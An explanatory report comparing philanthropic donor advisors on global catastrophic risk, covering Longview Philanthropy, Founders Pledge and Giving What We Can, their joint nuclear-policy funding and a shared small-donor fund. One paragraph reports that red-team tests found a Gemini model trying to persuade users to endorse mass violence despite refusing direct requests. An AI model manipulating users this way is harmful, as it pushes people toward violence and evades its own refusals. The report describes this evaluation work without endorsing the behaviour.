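# Longview Philanthropy and its peers: how donor advisors on global catastrophic risk differ and work together

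## How Longview and four peers recruit and advise donors

Longview Philanthropy is a donor advisor, an organisation that helps people decide where to give and often investigates and arranges the grants. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. It works mainly with major donors, usually people able to give $100,000 or more a year. It focuses on global catastrophic risk, the risk of worldwide harm from events such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. Four other organisations steer private money toward these risks and other causes. Founders Pledge recruits entrepreneurs, Generation Pledge recruits heirs, Effective Giving began in the Netherlands and advises wealthy donors, and Giving What We Can accepts a pledge from anyone.

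A pledge is a public or private commitment to give a set share of income, wealth, business proceeds or inheritance. A pooled fund combines many donors' money and lets grantmakers choose the recipients. Co-funding means that two or more funders coordinate to support the same project. Fungibility is the extent to which one donor's gift replaces money that another donor would have given. If a foundation would have covered a think tank's whole budget anyway, a new donor's $200,000 gift to the think tank mostly frees $200,000 for the foundation to spend elsewhere.

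### From first meeting to follow-up

Advisors start by discussing what the donor cares about and how much they plan to give. Longview Philanthropy said in early 2025 that its staff then arrange private teaching for people who give more than $1 million a year. The teaching covers some or all of AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy, and the donor is often new to the subject. Staff also introduce the donor to experts and other philanthropists, recommend particular grants, check the organisations that would receive the money, help with logistics and later assess what the grants achieved. Giving What We Can's profile *Longview Philanthropy* also lists residential summits and help with planning a whole portfolio. A donor who wants less involvement can pay into a pooled fund and let the grantmakers choose the grants.

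Organisations built around a pledge start working with donors earlier. A founder can pledge before she sells her company, and it may be years before she has to decide where to give the money.

### Longview: specialist advice for a few large donors

Longview's older service, for people giving over $1 million a year, was still its core business as of early 2025. That year it added a lighter service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI work and already accept the case for doing so. These donors get an introductory call with the chief executive, Simran Dhaliwal, or an AI grantmaker, who matches them with grants according to their interests, country and industry. They can also join the private Frontier AI Fund. Longview has also looked for such donors through group sessions for finance professionals in December 2024 and for employees of a technology company in February 2025.

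Going into 2026, Longview Philanthropy still used the $100,000 threshold and described its main offer to donors above it as access to private funds for AI, nuclear weapons policy and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally). As of November 2026, it gives no minimum on its *About* page and welcomes donors at every stage, including first-time philanthropists, but on its Frontier AI Fund page it still invites people looking to give over $100,000.

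Donors pay nothing for the advice. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, pays much of the cost. Open Philanthropy reported one grant of $15.2 million toward Longview's operations.

Longview's best argument for its model is that new money does little if it goes to a project the biggest funders would have paid for anyway, so an advisor needs to know which good projects those funders will not fully fund. Some need a donor from a particular country or industry, and others are better off with several backers than with one. Longview told prospective donors in a post that gaps like these can make an extra gift several times more valuable than the same sum from existing donors. The post was a pitch and gave no calculation for that multiple, but the underlying reasoning is sound. Finding the gaps takes close knowledge of what other funders plan to do.

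Longview has grown quickly around this idea, from two AI grantmakers in early 2025 to six by the end of the year. In November 2026 it listed ten people in its AI programme and four in its nuclear programme. It still aims to reduce biological threats, though it lists no separate programme for them. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page, the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025. For 2025, the latest year for which it has given a total, Longview reported directing over $50 million to more than 50 projects through its private funds, public funds and individual advice.

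### Founders Pledge: entrepreneurs first, causes later

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. Its members promise to give what Founders Pledge has described only as a "meaningful portion" of the proceeds when they sell a company or its shares. Membership is free. According to Founders Pledge's *Support our mission*, the organisation also takes no cut of the pledges, which it says allows it to advise objectively. Founders Pledge's *Unlocking extraordinary impact* put its 2025 running costs at $11.6 million. Foundations, companies and some members cover these costs.

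In *Our story*, Founders Pledge argues for recruiting entrepreneurs on the grounds that they could do a great deal of good with their money but often lack the time, tools or knowledge to direct it well. Its president, David Goldberg, made the case more sharply in August 2026 in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, written with Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) wrote that the moment when a founder's shares turn into cash is disorienting, with lawyers, financial advisors and colleagues all offering opinions, and that some would-be donors go back to work and let the moment pass. A pledge made beforehand gives the founder a commitment to act on and somebody to call.

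*Funding high-impact global change*, Founders Pledge's report on 2025, covers causes as varied as treatment for parasitic worms, infant vaccination, climate policy and nuclear diplomacy. Founders Pledge's largest recommended grant to date, $23 million, went to DEPLOY/US, an American climate group. For catastrophic risks it runs the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, a pooled fund open to members and non-members. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* page presents the fund as quicker and more independent than the largest funders, and willing to start new projects. One of the fund's specialities is backchannel diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropy gives only $1 million to $4 million a year to such programmes involving the United States, so a modest fund can make a large difference there.

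### Pledges from income and inheritance

Giving What We Can asks for less money from far more people. Its 10% Pledge is a lifetime commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities, and a Trial Pledge lets people try the habit first. Giving What We Can assesses evaluators, the organisations that investigate charities or projects and recommend or fund the best, and passes on the recommendations of those it trusts. It does not evaluate individual charities itself.

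Giving What We Can's case rests on making such giving normal, and it has tried to measure its success. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* estimates that the average new pledger will give about $100,000 over a lifetime and, after adjustments, attributes $15,000 of that to the organisation's work. This is an unusually modest claim for a fundraising body, and it is based on surveys and modelling that Giving What We Can calls uncertain.

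Generation Pledge also uses a pledge, asking heirs to commit part of their inheritance. Much like founders, heirs can decide to give, and learn about causes, before the money arrives and the family's lawyers start to plan around it. Effective Giving is more like Longview, since it also advises wealthy people on where to give. The table compares Longview, Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can, the three whose terms and sums appear above.

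| | Longview | Founders Pledge | Giving What We Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry threshold | $100,000 a year for AI grant advice; $1 million a year for the full service (2025 terms) | Entrepreneurs; no fixed sum | Open to anyone |
| Commitment asked | No pledge | Part of business proceeds | At least 10% of income for life, or a trial |
| Cost to the donor | None | No membership fee or cut of pledges | None to pledge; funders met $2.3 million of costs in 2025 |
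| Causes | Mainly AI and nuclear weapons, with some biosecurity | Global health, climate, catastrophic risks and others | Many; pledgers choose their charities |
| Public funds | Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund; the Emerging Challenges Fund closed to new donations in 2026 | Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, Climate Fund and others | Risks and Resilience Fund and others |
| Latest yearly sums | Over $50 million directed (2025) | $1.5 billion pledged, $359 million contributed, $297 million granted (2025) | Over $80 million in donations recorded a year |

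The sums in the last row measure different things. Pledged money has only been promised, and at Founders Pledge it depends on whether companies are ever sold. Since 2015 its members have pledged over $13.6 billion and moved $1.9 billion, about a seventh as much. Contributed money is money the donor has given up, but it may still be in a charitable account. Granted money has gone out to charities, and only part of it follows the advisor's recommendations. At Founders Pledge that part was $193 million in 2025, or $196 million according to its annual report. Longview uses "directed" for both money its grantmakers controlled and money clients gave on its advice. Giving What We Can records what its donors report, whether or not it influenced them.

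Returns on running costs are also hard to compare, because organizations calculate them differently. Founders Pledge advertises that each dollar it received for operations in 2025 moved $31.10 to the charitable sector. That figure is roughly the year's contributions divided by the year's running costs, and it doesn't subtract what members would have given anyway. Giving What We Can claims a multiplier of 7, but counts only donations it believes it caused. The cruder method would give it a multiplier of about 35, based on $80 million of recorded donations and $2.3 million of costs.

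### Depth or reach

The advisors differ mainly on whether to know a few causes very well or to meet as many potential donors as possible. Longview has one officer who leads on AI security (preventing the theft, sabotage or escape of advanced models), another who leads on technical governance, such as verifying how others use computing power, and colleagues who focus on American policy or digital minds. Founders Pledge lists three people on its catastrophic-risk team. In the first half of 2026, the Founders Pledge fund and members made five AI grants worth just under $1.2 million, about a tenth of what Longview's Frontier AI Fund paid out in its first nine months.

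Founders Pledge could reply that a small programme can still have depth, and its account of those five grants, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026), gives this some support. The largest grant, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI. Its tests had shown Google's Gemini model trying to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though the model refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Because this happened before the grant, it supports the choice of recipient but doesn't show what the money achieved. The grant pays for FAR.AI's next set of tests, which the European Union's AI Office needed before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Another $200,000 funded a six-month effort by Apart Research toward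 the same deadline. Both grants address narrow, time-sensitive gaps of the kind a specialist would hope to find.

Reach is the stronger of the two arguments for a generalist advisor, though. Founders Pledge advised 254 members and their families in 2025 and took in 241 new members, who didn't have to believe in AI risk to join. Longview's $100,000 service is designed for donors who already understand the case, so it turns such people away. An entrepreneur who joins Founders Pledge with a vague interest in climate may fund a dialogue between nuclear powers two years later. Six members did something similar when they joined the fund in a $550,000 grant to Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risk, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*.

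Longview also recruits undecided donors, since its service for the largest donors begins with education. It says three donors signed the Giving Pledge, the billionaires' promise to give away most of their fortunes, after it introduced them to it. Longview could also argue that reaching donors is worth less if most of them then choose other causes. To match Longview's $50 million on catastrophic risks, Founders Pledge would have to send about a quarter of the $193 million that went to its recommendations in 2025 to catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge's risk fund is much smaller. The report on 2024 shows $5.1 million contributed and $2.1 million granted, although members also give to such projects directly.

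Whether that counts against Founders Pledge depends on how one ranks the causes. Someone who thinks deworming and AI safety are about equally good uses of a dollar will see the whole $193 million as success, while someone who thinks catastrophic risks matter far more will see only a small part of the organisation's work as useful. It would help to have an estimate of how much each donor would have given to these risks without an advisor, but neither the $50 million nor the $193 million is adjusted for that.

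Donors who rely on specialists risk adopting their opinions along with their knowledge. In a comment on Longview's appeal for donations at the end of 2025, one person endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund, arguing that broad field-building would mostly recruit people to study whether today's AIs are conscious and would do little for the long-term future. The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was the goal, and that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to pursue it. Both knew the field well and still disagreed, so a donor without that background can do little but choose whom to trust. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which lets it back confidential or risky projects but leaves outsiders little to check. Giving What We Can has assessed Longview's grantmaking on catastrophic risks but not its advisory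 work.

### Competing for AI wealth

For years the advisors could serve largely separate groups of donors, namely founders, heirs and salaried professionals. Employees of AI companies can be both founders and salaried professionals, and as a group they suddenly have a great deal of money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price before the listing. One per cent of that would be sixteen times what Longview directed in 2025. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary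 and revocable.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modelled projection that assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

Each advisor has some connection to these people. Longview employs a donor advisor for AI and had courted technology workers well before the listing. Founders Pledge's members include David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and now runs the AI company Ineffable Intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues Amanda Askell and Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Giving What We Can reports that several pledgers who now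 give $1 million or more say the pledge affects how much they give, but it does not say where those pledgers work. Coefficient Giving, which pays for much of Longview, now calls itself an advisor as well as a funder and seeks donors who give over $250,000 a year.

Transformer named Longview among the advisors likely to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, though this is a forecast, not a record of clients. The publication disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher. The advisors don't have to compete for every donor. The same engineer could sign the 10% Pledge, join Founders Pledge after starting a company and give through Longview's fund, and all three organisations might then count the same gift in their totals.

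Founders Pledge has said the most in public about what it would offer this group. Allardice and Goldberg warn against donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later, with no deadline. They write that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out only around a quarter of their assets each year, some of it to other donor-advised funds. They want providers that get money out to charities and independent evaluators that compare causes. Founders Pledge runs donor-advised funds itself, and in 2025 it added investment options so that members' money could grow while they decided where to give. Goldberg would presumably reply that its accounts come with advice. Members also granted $297 million in a year when they contributed $359 million.

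Not all the new donors will want to fund AI safety. In July 2026 a group of AI workers gave $40 million to improve the lives of farmed animals after a technology podcast covered the subject, as Fore (2026) reported in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*. A generalist advisor can serve such donors without changing its programme. Longview has made substantial grants for animal welfare in the past, but its two grantmaking teams work on AI and nuclear weapons.

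For those who do want to fund AI safety, the source of their wealth can be a problem that a specialist may handle better. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and told Transformer that it has been even stricter in practice. An advisor whose clients all came from Anthropic would struggle to fund the organisations that check Anthropic's work. It would need to find donors who made their money elsewhere, or another advisor who knew some.

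## Joint funding by Longview and Founders Pledge

When Founders Pledge launched its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, it already planned to share grants with other funders. Its launch post gave three situations in which a single donor may be unable to support a project: the project costs too much, the recipient prefers several backers, or a varied group of supporters would send the public a useful signal about the organisation. Founders Pledge staff were already in touch with other grantmakers concerned with humanity's long-term future and thought they might fund some projects together, but they named no partners.

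Founders Pledge and Longview have since worked together most clearly on nuclear policy. Both are founding members of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that announced its first awards in January 2026. But none of those awards lists both as backers.

### Why nuclear policy

Longview entered the nuclear field because the field's largest donor was leaving. The MacArthur Foundation had supplied about half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security (54% of $51.9 million in 2018 by one count, 45% of $81 million by another) and planned to stop in 2023. Longview reasoned that many capable people would soon need support, and that this was a good time to turn the field toward the worst risks. It launched a nuclear programme in December 2021. Its first grant, $1.6 million, went to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly to develop and promote policies that make a conflict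 less likely to escalate into nuclear war. Longview expected to grant up to $10 million at first, but withdrew that figure in December 2022 because it was looking for new funders. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* records a further $500,000 over two years to support the grantmaking of Carl Robichaud, who leads the programme.

Founders Pledge came to nuclear weapons through its research on conflict between great powers, and it funds unofficial talks between them. Longview also funds such talks, along with applied research and training for future officials. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* gives three reasons for sharing grants with partners: to avoid duplication, commission neglected work and remain able to act quickly. Neither organisation could replace MacArthur's funding on its own. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of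 Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated the gap at about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new funders such as Longview.

Nuclear policy may also look like the main area of joint funding because more of the work is public. The consortium names the members behind each award, whereas Longview sends reports on its private AI funds only to donors.

### How the consortium works

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded nuclear security work since 1983, organised the consortium and announced it on 22 April 2025. (The foundation became the Andrew Carnegie Foundation in June 2026, according to Ford (2026), in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name*.) The members offered up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced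 by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). The other up to $6.2 million came from Longview, Founders Pledge, an anonymous donor and PAX sapiens, which runs a nuclear-risk programme called Open Nuclear Network. The announcement did not list these four members' individual contributions.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) set out the members' procedure that June. Applicants could request $50,000 to $750,000 over at most two years, and began with a concept note of up to 1,000 words. All the members assessed each note, then invited some applicants to write a fuller proposal, which went to outside experts and to whichever members were still interested. Each of those members decided for itself whether to fund the proposal, and issued its own grant agreement. A member could also contact an applicant the group had not chosen.

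The consortium's members share applications and their opinions of them, but each controls its own money. So it is not a pooled fund in the usual sense, although Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* says it "pools resources across funders."

Separate agreements can be harder for recipients to manage. In the first round, Longview generally capped overheads at 10%, Carnegie and PAX sapiens allowed 15%, and Founders Pledge set no firm limit, so a university with two funders might have had to satisfy two sets of terms. For the next call, the members adopted a single 15% limit and promised to reduce reporting requirements on shared projects where they could.

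The members also have an incentive to agree. According to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, proposals with several backers can receive matching funds. If Longview likes two proposals equally and Carnegie likes only one of them, the match makes the one they both like a better use of Longview's money, because each dollar brings extra money with it. But an unusual proposal with one enthusiastic backer may lose out to a safer one that two members quite like. Neither call for proposals gives a rate or a source for the match, so it is hard to tell how much matching influenced the awards.

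### The first round

The first call drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 awards worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). About one application in forty succeeded. Longview counted more than $68 million in promising proposals, about twelve times the amount awarded.

The process was slow. Members had expected to decide by the end of September 2025, but Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Council on Strategic Risks* dates one of the grants to 11 December, and the public announcement came on 29 January 2026.

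Three of the awards concern nuclear weapons in space. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, will study whether new technology could detect nuclear warheads in orbit. Other awards pay for wargames about limited nuclear strikes, an estimate of China's nuclear programme based on open sources, and a model of the effects of nuclear war.

Carnegie listed the backers of each award but not how much each had paid. On the same day, it published its own contributions to eight of the awards in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). Subtracting each contribution from the award's total gives the amount the other backers must have paid. In the table, "unnamed" stands for "Other Funder(s)" on Carnegie's list.

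| Recipient | Total award | Paid by Carnegie | Paid by others (inferred) | Other backers listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $680,000 | $385,000 | $295,000 | Longview, unnamed |
| New America | $650,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 | Longview, unnamed |
| MIT | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | Longview, unnamed |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | $491,000 | $300,000 | $191,000 | Longview, PAX sapiens, unnamed |
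| Council on Strategic Risks | $487,000 | $350,000 | $137,000 | Longview, unnamed |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | $473,500 | $300,000 | $173,500 | Longview, unnamed |
| Search for Common Ground | $450,000 | $450,000 | $0 | None |
| Inter Mediate | $440,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 | Founders Pledge |
| Perry World House | $385,000 | $0 | $385,000 | Longview, PAX sapiens, unnamed |
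| Center for a New American Security | $317,500 | $0 | $317,500 | Longview, PAX sapiens, unnamed |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | $275,000 | $0 | $275,000 | Longview, PAX sapiens, unnamed |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $190,000 | $0 | $190,000 | Longview, PAX sapiens, unnamed |

Carnegie paid $2.985 million, or 55% of the total, and the other funders paid about $2.45 million. Longview backed ten awards and Founders Pledge backed one, to Inter Mediate, a group whose staff include former diplomats and senior United Nations officials. Inter Mediate will use the money for talks between nuclear experts from pairs of countries such as India and Pakistan. Founders Pledge paid $40,000 of this award, according to its impact report.

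Longview's contribution is harder to determine. Longview and unnamed funders were the only backers besides Carnegie on five awards, and together they paid $1,055,500. PAX sapiens joined them on the other five, bringing the non-Carnegie funding for those awards to $1,358,500. Longview and the unnamed funders therefore paid between $1.06 million and $2.41 million in all, and Longview's own share could be well below that.

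The unnamed funders appear on all ten awards that Longview backed and on neither of the others. They may be donors who give on Longview's advice, or the consortium's anonymous donor may have made the same choices. They are less likely to be a general source of matching money, since Inter Mediate also had two backers but no unnamed funder. These explanations are inferred from which funders are listed together.

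### Why Founders Pledge gave so little through the consortium

Founders Pledge's $40,000 was less than 1% of the round and about 2% of the $1.68 million that its fund granted in 2025. Founders Pledge made larger grants for nuclear projects that year. It gave $400,000 to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute to research how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun, and $250,000 to Pacific Forum for talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts.

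One possible explanation is that Founders Pledge may prefer to help design projects, which would give it less use for an open call, where applicants bring their own ideas. It developed the proposal for the $400,000 grant with the researcher Jeffrey Lewis, starting from work by its fund manager, Christian Ruhl, on limiting the damage after deterrence fails.

A shortage of cash may also have been a factor. The fund took in $8.25 million in 2025, but Founders Pledge said the strong funding came late in the year. The fund's all-time totals imply that it began 2025 with only about $800,000. This explanation is tentative, because that figure is hard to reconcile with the $5.1 million of contributions reported for 2024.

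The awards don't fit neatly with a division of work in which Founders Pledge took diplomacy and Longview took research. Longview backed three projects close to Founders Pledge's interests: a dialogue series on keeping nuclear weapons out of space, a project on a shared agenda for China and the West, and another on building confidence between Washington and Beijing. If the two advisors did agree on who would pay for what, they didn't go by subject alone.

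### Shared recipients, separate grants

Longview and Founders Pledge have funded different projects at some of the same organisations. Longview helped pay for the Center for a New American Security's consortium project on how Russia might exploit a crisis elsewhere. Founders Pledge separately gave the think tank $250,000 for a dialogue on AI governance with experts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This looks like parallel funding rather than a joint decision.

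Both advisors have also directed money to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank separate from the foundation that runs the consortium. Longview and its partners gave it $190,000 for the work on China and the West. Donors advised by Founders Pledge had already given it $2.5 million in January 2024 to launch the project "Averting Armageddon", according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. Founders Pledge later arranged another $300,000, from its fund and a syndicate of donors, for the think tank's work on AI competition between the United States and China. Founders Pledge did not name the donors, so Longview clients could be among them, but nothing published suggests that they are.

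The two funders are also linked, more loosely, through the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Its James Martin Center shared Founders Pledge's $400,000 grant, and the institute is a partner in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's consortium project, which Longview backed. New America's award addresses much the same question as the Founders Pledge grant, which is how to stop a nuclear war from escalating after the first weapon has gone off. New America is studying whether deterrence can be restored, and the James Martin Center is studying how to negotiate an end to the fighting. The two grants could complement each other or overlap, and a shared pool of applications should help funders see which.

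Because Longview reports privately, outsiders cannot fully compare its AI grants with those of Founders Pledge. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made AI grants to FAR.AI, Apart Research, the EvalEval Coalition (which makes the results of AI tests easier to compare), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Future Matters. When Founders Pledge mentions sharing the cost of a grant, it credits its own community, which gave a fifth of FAR.AI's grant and half of Apart Research's. Longview may support some of the same groups, but Founders Pledge does not mention coordinating these grants with it.

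Founders Pledge's main partner in biosecurity is Coefficient Giving, and the two try to bring in new donors together. Founders Pledge has supported groups including Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on protective equipment and germicidal light, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which launched an open-source screening tool to help prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA. Longview lists no separate biosecurity programme, so joint funding with Founders Pledge seems less likely in this area.

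### New money or old money

Carnegie hoped the consortium would attract donors new to the field, including people worried about existential threats and emerging technologies. In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, Robichaud predicted "a new wave of philanthropic interest". The one clear recruit so far is the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation that joined in time to fund the second round, according to its *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). The foundation didn't say how much it would give. It had already spent two years strengthening its work on international security, so some of the money might have gone to nuclear projects without the consortium.

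Most of the money in the first round came from funders already committed to the field. Carnegie calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, and it included its eight consortium grants in a package of 20 nuclear grants. It might well have spent the $2.985 million on nuclear projects anyway. It had supported the Council on Strategic Risks since 2020, and Longview's first nuclear grant went to the same group. A joint award to an organisation that both funders already knew may replace two separate ones.

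Founders Pledge argues that promising nuclear projects often need more money than one funder can provide, and that the consortium can make larger grants than any member could alone. The size of the consortium's awards doesn't support this. They averaged $453,000, close to the $437,000 average of the 12 grants Carnegie made outside the consortium that day. Princeton University received $800,000 from Carnegie alone, more than any project received from the consortium. The $2.5 million for "Averting Armageddon" was larger still.

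The consortium is not an entirely new idea, although Carnegie and Founders Pledge both called it the first of its kind. Carnegie had previously run a joint request for proposals with the MacArthur Foundation that produced 11 grants. The new consortium has more members, and some raise money from donors an older foundation would rarely meet.

Whether that money counts as new depends on the starting point. Compared with 2021, before Longview had a nuclear programme, gifts from its clients and from technology entrepreneurs are probably new money for the field. But the two advisors had raised money for nuclear work, or set up funds to do so, before the consortium existed. Toma had already allowed for Longview's arrival when estimating a $5 million annual gap, so counting Longview's consortium grants toward closing that gap would count them twice. This evidence suggests that the advisors brought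 in new money and the consortium mostly helped them coordinate it.

Coordination can still be useful. An applicant can reach five funders with one short note, and a small team such as Longview's sees hundreds of ideas and other funders' reactions to them. If Carnegie covers $400,000 of a $600,000 project, Longview can help fund the remaining $200,000 and keep more of its own money for other projects. But funders who read the same applications together may come to the same mistaken view, and an applicant then loses several chances at once. The rule that members can act alone gives some protection. For example, Carnegie gave Search for Common Ground its whole $450,000 after no other member chose to contribute.

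The second round will be a better test. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) set a deadline of 29 May 2026 and offered grants of up to $1 million over three years, or smaller grants of $50,000 to $200,000. It also made explicit that the partners do not all have to agree on a grant. Members expected to announce decisions in late autumn or winter. In late November 2026, Longview's fund page still listed results only for the first round.

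If the first awards all count toward the original $10.2 million, about $4.8 million remains. Carnegie has only about $1 million of its promised $4 million left, so the other founding funders would have to provide around $3.7 million, about 50% more than they and any other backers paid in the first round. Founders Pledge could afford to give more this time, since it had $7.46 million in its fund in December 2025 and planned to spend most of it in the following quarters. The Global Challenges Foundation could also cover part of the $3.7 million. But if its money only helps the consortium reach $10.2 million, the consortium will have added a donor without raising more than it originally promised.

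## The fund Longview ran with Giving What We Can

Longview also worked with Giving What We Can on the Emerging Challenges Fund, which was for people who might give a few hundred dollars. The fund opened in August 2022 and closed to new donations in 2026. Longview chose the grants. Giving What We Can came up with the idea for the fund and wrote its public reports until November 2023. After that, it evaluated the fund and began sending it money.

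### A fund for newcomers

In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) explained that Giving What We Can saw a need for a fund backing larger, easily understood projects that would help the future go well. Giving What We Can asked Longview to choose the grants because of Longview's reputation. The two organisations first called the fund the Longtermism Fund, after the view that people today should do much more to protect future generations.

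Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can announced the fund shortly before the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which they expected to bring many newcomers to longtermism. Some might change careers, but for most, donating would be the easiest way to help. The two organisations hoped the fund might eventually grow like GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars in donations a year.

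Small donors could already give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supported individuals and young projects. Its grants could be hard to understand without knowing the field. The new fund would choose organisations whose case for funding interested donors could generally follow, or that would benefit from having many backers. One commenter on the announcement suspected the best projects might be too hard to explain. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied that he might share some of that intuition, but that Longview could refer such projects to other funders. He no longer held that view after evaluating both funds the following year.

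Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) announced the fund's first four grants, which totalled $175,000 and were funded by 295 donors. The Center for Human-Compatible AI received $70,000, the biosecurity group SecureBio $60,000, the research organisation Rethink Priorities $30,000 and the Council on Strategic Risks $15,000. Longview's nuclear programme had already given the Council on Strategic Risks far more.

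Longview generally picked the fund's grants from projects it was already investigating for its other donors. This saved research time, but it also meant one of those donors could often have funded the project instead.

### The 2023 evaluation

Before 2023, Giving What We Can recommended funds if it trusted the organisations that managed them. In 2023 it began to evaluate those organisations, starting with a survey of 16 fundraising groups. The survey asked which evaluators the groups might start relying on after a favourable review, and six named Longview.

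Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest in the evaluation, because it had started the fund and was still writing its publicity. It also belonged to the same legal entity as Longview. Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can handed the fund's communications to Longview, and the fund took its new name. Giving What We Can said it did this to reach a more impartial decision. The change helped, but Townsend, the evaluation's main author, had helped write the launch announcement.

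The researchers had about ten working days for each organisation, including a good part spent on planning and discussion. Longview showed them nearly the full reasoning behind several of the fund's grants, but only what it had told donors about the rest. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six grants or investigations outside the fund, with confidential details removed. Neither main researcher had deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Staff at Founders Pledge and Effective Giving commented on a draft.

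Townsend was impressed by Longview's network of expert advisors and by how it weighed the case for and against a grant. For one grant from the fund, Longview consulted two independent experts and the project's previous funder, and made some of the money conditional on first-year results. The researchers found no significant gaps in the reasoning. But the project was in a technical area they didn't know, so they had to trust Longview and its advisors on most of the key facts.

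The researchers could better check Longview's forecasts for an older grant from outside the fund, because they knew the recipient and could compare the forecasts with public information. The recipient had done at least as well as Longview predicted, which is encouraging, but this is only one grant. The researchers also saw only one case in which Longview had investigated a project thoroughly and then decided not to fund it, so they learned little about how well Longview rejects weak proposals.

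Their main criticism of the grantmaking was that some investigations were much less thorough than others. At least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. It also ranked the available projects against one another rather than holding each to a fixed standard. Longview persuaded the researchers that this might suit an organisation making few grants, and said it would reconsider if the number grew. It supported more than 50 projects in 2025, but Giving What We Can never repeated the evaluation.

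The researchers also criticised the fund's public reports. Longview's internal documents almost always discussed a grant's possible downsides, but the published reports left them out. In the first report, for example, Longview's comments on the four grants give only reasons in favour. Giving What We Can wrote the reports and accepted much of the blame.

Giving What We Can recommended the fund and planned to give it half of the Risks and Resilience Fund, its own pooled fund for catastrophic risks. The other half would go to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had more room to improve its processes. The researchers could not tell which of the two would do more good with an extra dollar. The recommendation therefore meant only that Longview's grants looked plausibly very cost-effective and that the researchers knew of no clearly better option, though they had not yet examined Founders Pledge's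 Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

### What a $100 gift achieves

Suppose a research institute needs $100,000 and one of Longview's major donors is ready to give all of it. If a nurse gives $100 to the public fund, which passes it to the institute, the major donor needs to give only $99,900. The institute still gets $100,000, and the major donor keeps the other $100.

The effect of the nurse's gift depends on what the major donor does with that $100. If the major donor spends it on another project that does 90% as much good per dollar, her gift achieves 90% of what she hoped. If the major donor keeps it, her gift has only made the major donor $100 richer. If nobody else would have filled the gap, her $100 pays for work at the institute that would not otherwise have happened.

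When they launched the fund, Longview and Giving What We Can told donors that major funders would often respond to its grants by giving less to the same organisations. Townsend likewise judged that the Emerging Challenges Fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to displace other funders' money.

Townsend did not count this as a flaw, because the displaced money could still go to good projects. Longview might also be the better funder for a particular grant, for example if it could give the recipient more support. And if every funder tries to avoid paying for what another would cover, a good project may get nothing. One file Townsend read included a calculation Longview had designed to prevent this, though Longview had removed the details.

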